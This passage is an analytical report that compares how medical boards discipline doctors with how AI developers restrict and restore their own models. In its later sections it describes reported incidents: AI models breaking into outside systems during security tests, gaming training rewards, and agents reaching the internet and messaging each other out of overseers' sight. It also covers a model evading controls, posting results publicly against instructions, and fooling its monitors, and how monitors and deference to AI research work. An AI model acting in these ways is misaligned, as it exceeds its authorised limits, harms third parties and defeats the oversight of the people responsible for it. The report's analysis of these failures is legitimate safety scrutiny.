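| 1994 | Closed in fiscal 1992–94 | 355 days on average, or 1,159 if the complaint arose from malpractice | A new system of priorities, but the same administrative delays |
| 1998 | 52 closed in fiscal 1997, none arising from malpractice | 200 days on average, but up to about six years | New reports on the age of cases, but some cases still languished |
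| 2011 | Those needing board action in fiscal 2010 | 76% took more than 180 days | Implemented |
| 2017 | All received in 2016 | 24% closed late, and another 12% or so were still open and late | Implemented |
| 2026 | Closed in fiscal 2024 | 78% took more than 180 days | Due in early 2027 |

The counting methods distort each of the last three late shares, which appear to show a recovery followed by a collapse. The 2010 figure probably leaves out the quickest dismissals, because those complaints never needed action by the board. The auditors checked the 2016 complaints before the slowest had finished. The 2024 figure includes complaints that had waited for years.

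The latest audit allows only a rough comparison with 2016, because it does not give the number of complaints that arrived and closed late within fiscal 2024. Of the 1,069 complaints the board opened that year, 160 (15 percent) were still open and more than 180 days old at the end of it. The matching share for 2016 was a little over 12 percent, and those complaints had at least two more months to become late. This suggests that the board handled new complaints less badly than the 78 percent figure implies. The other 582 overdue complaints had arrived before fiscal 2024 began.

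### Why did the fixes not hold?

Three of the five follow-ups recorded the recommendations as implemented, but this meant only that the board had taken the recommended steps. The 1982 follow-up did not show whether complaints moved faster as a result. In 2017 the auditors told the board to continue some new measures and assess their effect, and six months later they marked that recommendation as done. That was too soon to know how many of the complaints received since the audit would miss the 180-day limit. The follow-up to the 2026 audit is also due after six months.

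The board also built tools to spot delays but did not require staff to use them. By 2001 it had a report that flagged any case with no activity for 30 days, and it later developed another to track the main steps of each investigation. The investigations manager looked at the second report, but no policy required staff to act on the delays it showed. The 1996 follow-up had already named slow requests to doctors and slow assignment of outside consultants as problems, and the auditors found the same two delays almost thirty years later.

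The gaps between audits ranged from four to thirteen years, long enough for a fix to lapse unnoticed. The auditors now want staff to report regularly to the board's members on late complaints and the reasons for them. This may be the most useful of their 29 recommendations, because the members could notice a lapse without waiting for the next audit.

### The British reforms

The UK made much larger changes. The GMC replaced the criminal standard of proof with the civil one in 2008, and a separate tribunal service took over its hearings in 2012.

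In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2024) compared disciplinary outcomes in the UK and one US state, using two hand-coded sets of cases. They found the British outcomes harsher and more appropriate. They emphasise that the British system demands more legal expertise, gives decision-makers more guidance and includes more people from outside the profession. They recommend a similar model for the United States.

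Their comparison supports the British system as a whole but can't show which part of it matters. The two countries differ in their standard of proof, their tribunals, their guidance on sanctions and much else. The choice of state also affects the comparison, because American boards differ widely in how often they discipline doctors. And if the GMC sends only its worst cases to a tribunal, while an American board also decides milder ones, British sanctions would look harsher even if both countries treated the same offence identically.

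Lowering the standard of proof changes the result only where the evidence falls between the old threshold and the new one. In a hypothetical set of 100 hearings, 50 have overwhelming evidence, 30 have weak evidence, and 20 leave the panel members about 70 percent sure that the allegation is true. Moving to the civil standard adds 20 findings against doctors. If the members' confidence is accurate, about 14 of those findings are right and six are wrong. The reform achieves little if most cases are clearly strong or weak.

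American boards provide some evidence that the standard of proof does not determine how often a board disciplines doctors. Arizona's M.D. board ranked 11th of 54 in Oshel and Steinbrook's 2021–2023 ranking despite its higher standard, with about 1.06 serious actions per 1,000 doctors. Georgia's board, which uses the lower standard, ranked 53rd with 0.24. Two states can't settle the question, but other differences between these boards outweigh the effect of the standard of proof.

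The UK also introduced revalidation in December 2012, which requires doctors to show periodically that they are still fit to practise. Doctors gave up 7,994 licences in the three years before it began and 33,148 in the three and a half years after, about 3.6 times as many per year, according to GMC figures in *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* Many of these doctors may have stopped seeing patients long before, and the register doesn't distinguish them from doctors who were still practising. The reform certainly tidied the register, but these figures don't show that it removed unsafe doctors.

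### Reporting laws and public members

Texas and New Jersey have passed laws that require their boards either to check doctors in the NPDB or to enrol every licence holder in its alert service. Oshel and Steinbrook welcome both laws but give no results. Their figures end in 2023, too early to show much effect from the Texas law, which the governor signed in June of that year.

New Jersey would be a good place to look for an effect from the alerts. Its board took an average of 17 serious actions a year in 2021–2023 and ranked 47th. At Ohio's rate, it would have taken 83. If missing information was the main reason for that gap, the number should rise sharply once the alerts arrive, and by more than in similar states without such a law. If the number barely rises, the board probably lacks the staff or the will to act on what it learns.

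The best evidence on mandatory reporting by hospitals is the University of Washington finding that hospitals were more likely to report in states with strong penalties for failing to do so. This is a good argument for penalties, but it measured reporting, not patient safety. McIntosh and colleagues cite the study of 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing, at least 20 percent of which involved a report that somebody ignored. Better reporting would have done little for those patients unless the recipient had also acted.

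The evidence for adding public members is weaker still, since Law and Hansen found no significant effect. *Learning from Leading Peers* gives one reason to think a board's composition could matter. For the study, researchers interviewed leaders of seven boards that had recently adopted new policies. One leader recalled a panel that did not find patients credible enough to act against a fellow doctor accused of sexual misconduct. Public members might have judged those patients differently, but nobody can tell from one recollection. Oshel and Steinbrook want far fewer doctors on boards, which could hire independent physicians when a case needs medical expertise. A state that tried this would provide much better evidence than exists now.

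### How experts agreed on 56 reforms

The longest list of proposed reforms comes from *Protecting Patients from Egregious Wrongdoing by Physicians* (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2021), a study of board members and staff. It used a modified Delphi panel, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires until it is clear where they agree.

The panel's 40 members included doctors, public members, lawyers and executive staff from about half of the 71 boards in the United States and its territories. The researchers asked them which of their boards' practices, policies and laws protected patients especially well, and which their boards lacked but they wanted. The panellists then rated each proposal's importance in further surveys. They rated 51 recommendations highly according to the 2021 abstract, but 56 according to the team's later papers.

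The team then selected 11 recommendations for the 2023 paper discussed earlier. An advisory board, whose members became co-authors, helped sort the full list into five topics. From each topic the team chose proposals that seemed practical and likely to protect patients most, and that most boards could adopt without a new state law. The 11 include a committee to screen new complaints, investigators trained to interview traumatised patients, and a request that police tell the board about accusations against doctors even when they file no charges.

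A reform could therefore be left off the list of 11 because it needed legislation, however much good it might do. One reform left off for this reason was a proposal to make every sexual offence by a doctor a felony that others must report. *Protecting Patients from Physicians Who Inflict Harm*, by Pendo, McIntosh and colleagues, fills part of this gap by offering model wording for five state laws on how boards are made up, what others must report to them and how they decide cases.

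The panellists knew how boards work, and their agreement is a good reason to test these ideas. But it doesn't show that the ideas reduce harm, because the study did not compare patients' safety before and after a board adopted them. People who run boards may also prefer reforms that suit boards. Such a panel would be unlikely to conclude that boards should lose the power to decide cases, a power the GMC has lost.

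*Learning from Leading Peers* (2025) reports that most of the recommendations have not spread widely. The seven boards in its interviews had each adopted at least one notable reform, but they were split almost evenly between high and low rates of serious discipline. If the reforms had large effects, one might expect most of these boards to rank near the top, but the sample is tiny and the reforms were recent. Those interviewed mentioned obstacles including too few staff, the loss of experienced members to term limits, and colleagues who thought new rules would burden doctors.

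In *Empowering Change*, McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026) describe a 75-minute workshop they held at the 2024 meeting of the boards' national federation to help boards past these obstacles. More than 100 people attended, and each received a template for planning one reform. Five months later, only 19 people answered a survey. Five of them said their board had put at least one recommendation into effect, and another five said theirs had no plans to. People whose boards had made progress had more reason to reply, so five in 19 probably overstates the success rate. A survey taken before the workshop may explain some of the reluctance. In it, 84 percent wanted more uniform policies across all boards, but only 59 percent thought their own board would benefit from new policies.

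### Do disciplined doctors offend again?

Even a well-run board protects patients only if its sanctions work. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) found that Washington state's medical commission disciplined 975 doctors and physician assistants between 2008 and 2020, 66 of them (6.8 percent) more than once. The counts are not fully consistent, since these figures imply at least 1,041 disciplinary events and the paper reports 1,011.

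Many of these people had little time to reoffend, which keeps the 6.8 percent rate down. Someone the commission first disciplined in 2019 had only about a year. If first sanctions were spread evenly over the twelve years, the average follow-up was about six years. The commission had perhaps 30,000 to 41,000 licence holders during the period, so between 1.2 and 1.6 percent of them would face discipline in any six years. People with one sanction were therefore roughly four to six times as likely to receive another as the average licence holder was to receive any.

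Of that repeat discipline, 48 percent was for failing to comply with an earlier order, which only a disciplined doctor can do. Without those cases, the risk falls to two or three times the average. Some of the remaining excess may reflect closer scrutiny, or a second state's order over the same conduct, which the commission says happened often. The figures are consistent with sanctions working for most doctors, but also with many later offences never reaching the commission.

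McIntosh and colleagues cite a study in which about 20 percent of doctors who received severe sanctions were repeat offenders. That share is based on the doctors' earlier records, so it doesn't contradict the Washington figure, which is based on what happened after a first sanction of any kind.

In the Washington data, the first sanction also came late. Doctors who later reoffended had been licensed for an average of 8.2 years before their first complaint. They had an average of 3.2 complaints by the time they were first disciplined, and an average of 7.3 years passed between a complaint and that discipline. The commission suggests offering doctors help after a third complaint. That might prevent some harm, but the average repeat offender would get the offer only shortly before their first sanction.

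Sexual misconduct is the hardest category to assess. The repeat offenders whom the commission first disciplined for it made up only 6 percent of the total, or about four people. None received a second sanction for the same offence, but patients often don't report this kind of abuse. Two of the four solo practitioners in this group later broke the terms of their orders, which may have included limits meant to protect patients. Such small numbers are not very reassuring, especially since Philip Leonard in Texas faced a new complaint within about a year of regaining permission to treat women.

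Supervision has the best record with doctors who have addictions. *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* followed 802 US doctors who had signed contracts for treatment and monitoring of substance use. After five years, 79 percent had an unrestricted licence and were working, 11 percent had lost their licences, and 4 percent had died.

Among doctors who completed their contracts, 95 percent were still licensed, compared with 21 percent of those who did not. Doctors who relapse badly are unlikely to finish, so the gap does not measure the programme's effect. The study also followed doctors' careers but not their patients. Even so, the results support treating most addicted doctors, as the GMC did with Shipman, instead of striking them off, provided that someone keeps checking on them.

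Better evidence is hard to get. The editorial *Addressing Recidivism* calls data on repeat discipline sparse, and *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* describes the many obstacles a provider of remedial courses met when it tried to track its former students. According to a summary in California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, Grant and Alfred (2007) found that boards punish similar violations very differently. Researchers might be able to use this inconsistency by comparing doctors who were reprimanded in one state with doctors who were suspended in another for the same offence, then counting later complaints from every state where each doctor worked.

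### Moving away and coming back

A sanction can also fail because the doctor practises elsewhere. According to research cited by McIntosh and colleagues, between 20 and 39 percent of doctors in cases of severe wrongdoing resumed practice after an investigation, depending on the offence, some of them in a new state. Some may have returned safely after retraining, so these figures don't measure how often sanctions failed. But a doctor who abused patients or operated on them unnecessarily for money is a poor candidate to resume practice among people who don't know about it.

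The boards' national federation runs a database separate from the NPDB, the Physician Data Center. When one board disciplines a doctor, it alerts every other board that has licensed them. This works only if boards supply complete records, which they do inconsistently. Even after a prompt alert, each board decides for itself whether to act. The dermatologist in Georgia kept practising there without any public sanction, although two other states had taken action over his work.

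Doctors can also regain a lost licence in the same place. *The outcome of applications for restoration to the Medical Register* (Milroy, David and Ellson, 2020) reports that 76 doctors struck off by British tribunals applied to return between January 2012 and June 2020, and that tribunals readmitted 23 of them, or 30 percent. Among those refused, 96 percent had not shown insight into what they had done wrong and 79 percent had not shown that they had put it right. Outdated skills were a reason in only about a quarter of refusals. In five cases the tribunal also barred further applications indefinitely.

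Applicants succeeded 55 percent of the time with a lawyer and 24 percent without one. Milroy and colleagues say their data cannot explain the gap. Lawyers may have helped, or doctors with stronger cases may have been more willing to pay for a lawyer. It would be worrying if showing insight were partly a matter of preparation, because a dishonest doctor can learn to express remorse. The best check would be how the 23 doctors performed after their return, which a count of tribunal decisions can't show.

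### Conditions with consequences

Two recent California cases show how breaching conditions can end a doctor's right to practise without a new trial of the original allegations. Hans Yu, an obstetrician in Bakersfield, received probation in May 2025 over his care of three patients between 2018 and 2021. One had a stillborn baby and another had serious complications after a haemorrhage. His probation required him to pass a competency exam.

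In January 2026 the state's osteopathic board ordered him to stop practising because he had "failed to pass" a competency exam, according to KVPR's *Bakersfield obstetrician barred from practicing medicine until he passes competency exam* (2026). It is unclear whether he failed the exam or did not take it in time. He may take the exam more than once, and if he passes he returns to probation until May 2030.

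The exam shifted the burden of proof to Yu, who had to show that he was competent, so the board did not have to show again that he was dangerous. It is also much easier to establish that a doctor has not passed an exam than to prove negligence, which usually needs expert witnesses. But if an exam was necessary to establish that he could practise safely, the board could have required him to pass it before he treated anyone else, instead of letting about eight months go by.

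Grant Robicheaux, an orthopaedic surgeon in Orange County, lost his licence in August 2026. Prosecutors had charged him in 2018 with sexually assaulting five women, but those charges were dismissed. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to possessing an assault rifle and psilocybin, the drug in psychedelic mushrooms. The state's medical board initially let him keep his licence on probation if he avoided controlled substances, took random drug tests, attended support meetings and repaid more than $30,000 in costs.

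The board alleges that he then failed more than a dozen times in 2025 to check whether he had to take a test, and did not check in at all for the first 30 days of January. It also alleges that he refused to give a sample four times in 2025, attended no meetings that December and stopped paying after September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. surgeon who successfully fought sex assault charges loses his medical license*. The revocation is for these alleged breaches of probation and is not a finding that he assaulted anyone. It was unclear whether he had been working as a doctor.

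Oshel and Steinbrook consider most conditions of probation unenforceable, but these cases suggest that boards can enforce conditions that leave a record outside the doctor's control. For example, laboratory records show when a sample is missing, and exam records show whether the doctor passed. It is harder to check that a chaperone attends every intimate examination, because the board may hear of a breach only if a patient or member of staff complains.

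Compliance with an easily checked condition may be a poor measure of danger to patients. A surgeon with poor judgement could attend every meeting and pass every drug test. Missed payments could also lead a competent surgeon to lose his licence. The Washington commission suspected that many breaches came from confusion about what an order required. In 2017 it began assigning each disciplined doctor a compliance officer, with an introductory call and regular check-ins. Its study did not test whether breaches became rarer afterwards.

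An order that takes effect suddenly also affects the doctor's patients. Some of Yu's patients were close to their due dates when he had to stop. A patient advocate told KVPR that he had agreed to transfer them to other physicians, but that not every doctor nearby was taking new patients or accepted every form of insurance. The board's spokesperson said a departing doctor must ensure access to emergency care for at least 15 to 30 days after giving notice. That minimum is too short to cover a woman who is seven months pregnant until she gives birth. A board that issues such an order could also require the doctor to name a replacement in advance.

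## How fast do AI developers withdraw permissions from their own systems?

An AI developer can stop one of its own systems on the day it decides to. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both did this in 2026 after their models acted outside the limits set for them. Most of the delay came before the decision, while the people who could have stopped the system did not know what it was doing.

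The table lists the main cases. Most dates come from the two companies' own reports, and a dash marks a missing date. Several cases concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a training environment and receives rewards for its results.

| Incident | Discovery | Restriction | Outside disclosure | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: a Claude model breaks into outside systems during a security test | August | Covered by the halt in July | September | By 31 August, with other tests |
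| February: a Claude model in training games its rewards | February | Anthropic undoes three days of training | 31 August | Training resumes from an earlier version |
| Spring: Anthropic finds faults in its training environments | By April | April, a freeze on changes for about a month | 31 August | Each environment returns once fixed |
| From April: Claude models break into three organisations during security tests | 23–24 July | 23 July for tests, later for riskier training | 27 July to those it could reach, 30 July to the public | By 31 August, except some training |
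| An OpenAI model built for long tasks oversteps its limits in internal use | – | – | 20 July | Several weeks before 20 July |
| May to July: OpenAI agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | Late May by one team, 19 July by a security alert | 19 July | 21 July | 28 August for the largest training run |
| August: OpenAI finds that its model Astra may be exceptionally good at hacking | 7 August | 7 August | 7 August | 1 September, cleared for release |
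| September: an OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | 1 October, announced 23 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra does not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | – | Planned October release shelved | 28 September, in the press | – |

The restrictions differ in scope. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause that covered only the higher-risk training environments. The halt to security tests did not withdraw the models involved. At the end of August, some outside partners still had access to one of them, Claude Mythos 5, without its usual safeguards against hacking.

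### Discovery took longest

Four of the cases have enough dates to compare the intervals.

| Case | Incident to discovery | Discovery to restriction | Discovery to public disclosure | Restriction to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, January | About 7 months | – | About a month | – |
| Claude, three organisations | About 3 months for the earliest | Same day | 7 days | At most 39 days |
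| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 54 days from first internet access to the alert | Same day | 2 days | At most 40 days for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Same day | Same day | At most 5 days | 11 days |

In the first three cases, discovery took longer than any later step and depended heavily on outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its records on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. This claim is hard to prove, but the company had mostly been reviewing samples of its test records after the fact, and three months of those reviews had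 not found the intrusions.

Anthropic later reported that its first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had also missed a batch that included the January incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Any list of known incidents understates the time to discovery because it omits incidents that haven't been found yet, just as a medical board's closed cases omit those still pending.

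OpenAI's 54 days are harder to classify. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which was allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the evaluation continued after an alert in June. If the late-May sighting counts as discovery, OpenAI discovered the problem within days and took more than seven weeks to stop it.

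The company had another chance in early July. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the next day the security team opened an incident. The team fixed the faults it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the security evaluations resumed. But the people leading the response did not understand that the agents had been using the service to message each other. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and were exchanging messages again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm.

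This resembles the Duntsch case, in which hospitals knew about him while the Texas board did not, except that here the warning did not get through within a single company. OpenAI also restored the service too soon the first time. It had repaired the service without finding out why the agents were misusing it, so the danger returned.

Developers disclosed problems quickly when they found that their models had broken into somebody else's systems, but more slowly when the problem stayed inside the company. Anthropic disclosed the February rollback after about six months and the April freeze after more than four. Disclosure was also slow after a June incident involving a Medicare portal. The developer learned of the incident in August and reported it to the government in September.

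### Who decides to pause?

In their reports, both companies describe the restrictions as their own decisions. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, it told the US administration voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The companies mostly write "we", so it is unclear which executive or committee gave the order.

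OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

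This works like an interim suspension with the burden of proof reversed, because the activity stops unless someone shows that it is safe. Under such a rule, an alarm of this kind in late May could have stopped the agents within about an hour. But the rule only helps with activity that the monitors flag, and OpenAI estimates that running them adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity they cover. The September incident led to a pause on the same day, which is consistent with faster detection, though one case can't show that the new system was the reason.

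People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes treated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Its engineers were producing new environments faster than the company could check them. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments then in use for problems including impossible tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating.

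### Restoring permission

The same companies decided when to lift the restrictions, and the evidence they published varies a great deal.

The long-task model is the weakest case. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access after the model worked around several controls, including one meant to keep it off the public internet. OpenAI then trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity.

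One of those misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before doing any damage. Calling that low-severity judges the model by the outcome, which owed a lot to luck. On 20 July, OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since access returned. The same day, it linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Both statements can be true, because the first covered one model's internal use and the attack came from evaluations.

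A small test is particularly weak evidence about rare failures. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $r$ of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random test would need about 70,000 runs to have a good chance of catching a failure that rare. A developer can do much better by testing the situations most likely to cause trouble, but the result then depends on whether the developer thought of those situations.

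Before clearing Astra, OpenAI built a test around the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and added tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model. These results are much better evidence than the replay. But if OpenAI ran 100 such tests, for example, zero failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent. The test also measures whether Astra repeats a known failure, so it is weaker evidence about new ones.

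OpenAI itself made the decision to restart its largest training run on 28 August. According to the same post, it did so because the new security and safety requirements were in place. Two days earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, had published their independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

The September pause produced the most detailed case for restoring permission. OpenAI cut its research environments off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, from the company's statement, that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially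 exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain.

Outsiders could not examine that case until OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* three weeks after training had resumed. The day before publication, METR and Redwood reported several other weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

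Anthropic also restored permissions before an outside review. By 31 August it had resumed its security tests with tighter isolation and a classifier that blocks attempts to escape. It was still planning the METR investigation then. Two days later, Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished. Anthropic later signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

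Meanwhile, Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, since the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. It later concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in a simulated version of one incident. Two newer models did the same kinds of things about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic does not know how well these rates predict conduct outside a simulation, but they would have been useful before the tests resumed.

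There was a good reason not to wait for certainty. Security tests help a developer find out what a model can do before releasing it, so a long halt leaves the developer knowing less about a model that may already be in use. This is a reason to restart the tests under strict isolation, but a weaker reason to restart the training that makes models more capable.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

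The company's stated reason, which Axios quotes in part, is that if one developer pauses alone to put safety measures in place and its competitors carry on without strong protections, the least careful of them will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Under the threshold used earlier for medical boards, this adds falling behind a worse developer to the harms of an unnecessary restriction, so the developer needs stronger evidence of danger before it acts.

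The argument is somewhat persuasive for a halt of a year or more, but much less so for the pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks and did not stop either company from releasing new models. Anthropic paused some training that summer without a pledge requiring it to, so dropping the promise did not stop it from pausing.

A promise matters most, however, when it is hard to keep. Under the old policy, whether Anthropic had to pause depended on the model and its safeguards. Under the new one, it also depends on how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, and the company has a commercial interest in making it one way. A hospital would have a similar problem if it could keep a dangerous surgeon whenever its rivals were short of surgeons. Anthropic responds that the whole industry should slow down together, and in August it called for a lawful and verifiable way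 to do so as soon as possible.

### GPT-4o and the people who relied on it

Users can also refuse to accept a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users on the same day. Many protested, some because they preferred the older model's style and others because they had come to treat it as a companion. Within days the chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

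OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to replace it, not because of an urgent danger, so restoring it was easy. The company would presumably have resisted users' objections for longer if the model had just broken into another company. Still, it reversed the decision within days, even though the users who objected could have switched to a newer model immediately. A withdrawal that left users with nothing comparable would hurt them more, as it did the pregnant patients of the Bakersfield obstetrician.

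Inside a laboratory, the users who depend on a model are the laboratory's own researchers. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. It put safety and alignment work first when it moved the paused work on Astra into more secure environments. That order was sensible, but it also means that the researchers studying whether such models are safe were among those who most needed to regain access to them.

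### Permission to act and trust in judgement

All these restrictions concerned what a system could do or whether it could be released, so they don't show how quickly a developer could stop relying on a system's research judgement.

During one test, the long-task model found a better way to train a small language model and published the method on a public website, although its instructions were to post results only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method and used it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, and a Claude model also built on it. The method worked, but if it had contained a subtle error, closing the submission would not have removed the error from the work built on it.

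The developers also relied on AI judgement while restricting what AI could do. OpenAI's agents searched for the flaws that had to be fixed before training could resume. At Anthropic, an automated first pass selected 9.2 million of the 481 million records for Claude to review more closely. People could not have read that many, so some reliance on AI was probably unavoidable. But when Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

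The intervals in these cases can be measured because an unauthorised internet connection leaves a dated record, but a mistaken judgement about whether a model is safe may not leave one. To withdraw trust in such a judgement, a laboratory would have to find and recheck every decision that relied on it.

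## What would make withdrawing deference from AI researchers credible?

A laboratory's promise to stop relying on an AI system's judgement is credible only if the laboratory could keep it when the evidence is incomplete and few people can take over the system's work. How hard that would be depends on how much work the laboratory has already delegated to the system.

### How much do laboratories delegate?

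Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the underlying index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the "leads" level, the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

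These levels describe who does the work but don't capture whether anyone checks it. A task could count as AL4 whether the supervisor examines every conclusion or approves everything unread, and only the second supervisor is deferring to Claude. The share of research on which Anthropic defers could therefore be higher or lower than 26 percent. Anthropic also says it used its own models to make the ratings, so the index may itself involve some deference.

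Anthropic's monitoring figures show how little people can read. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 out of roughly a billion that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached people. That may be enough if the automated review picks the right 50, but people are then relying on it to choose what they see.

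Researchers also delegate some safety research to AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that safety work took about 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research in a sample week in July, compared with 6 percent for AI research as a whole. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research needs a lot of time but little computing.

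The best evidence of what these systems can do in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Claude had to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It proposed training methods and data, tried them, and used scores on public tests to improve them. It found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. According to Anthropic, the best methods also worked on tests withheld from Claude and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the safety gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

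The withheld tests are good evidence that Claude did more than learn the original tests. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure, and someone still has to decide whether a better score means a safer model. An earlier study, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 in the research post *Automated Alignment Researchers*, points to the same limit. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations. The systems in that study also found ways to cheat that Anthropic had not anticipated.

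### Proposals for handing over the research

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates two milestones. An "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) is a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. "Hand-off" comes when people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. A laboratory could reach the first without the second if, for example, people evaluated research as the system produced it and intervened only when they found a problem. Medical boards work in much the same way, so this arrangement would share their main weakness, which is that somebody has to notice the problem.

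People can notice a problem by judging the output or by judging the process that produced it. A reader who understands string theory can check a textbook's claims about it, but other readers have to rely on the authors' reputations and on peer review. Patients mostly have to judge doctors in this second way, and people may increasingly have to judge AI researchers the same way.

How well people can judge automated researchers' work depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks people are good at evaluating work that improves a clear numerical score, and fairly good at evaluating ordinary experimental science and mathematics. They have a much weaker record with conceptual questions, which they can only reason about. Some alignment research is conceptual, and a flawed argument that a model is safe could lead to a catastrophe, whereas a mistake in capabilities research might waste a training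 run. Carlsmith is still hopeful, because automated researchers could first do a great deal of experimental work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

Ryan Greenblatt considers a larger step, full deference, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. People could no longer contain the systems if they turned out to be seriously misaligned. He expects partial deference, and deference on only some tasks, to matter well before full deference.

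Greenblatt thinks that deferring in a rush would pose huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. But he expects keeping people in charge of every decision to become increasingly uncompetitive, and if time is very short, he thinks full deference is probably the best strategy left. His personal estimate, which he marks with a question mark, is that the systems would have a more than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, given a good start and a lead of about a month.

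He wants the systems to remain open to correction by people. But if they were secretly working against their developers, he says, recovering after the handover "isn't really a promising hope". Nearly all the protection then has to come from testing before the handover. The essay doesn't say so, but it follows that withdrawal is a realistic safeguard only while deference is partial, because a laboratory that has deferred on everything has also handed over the decision to withdraw.

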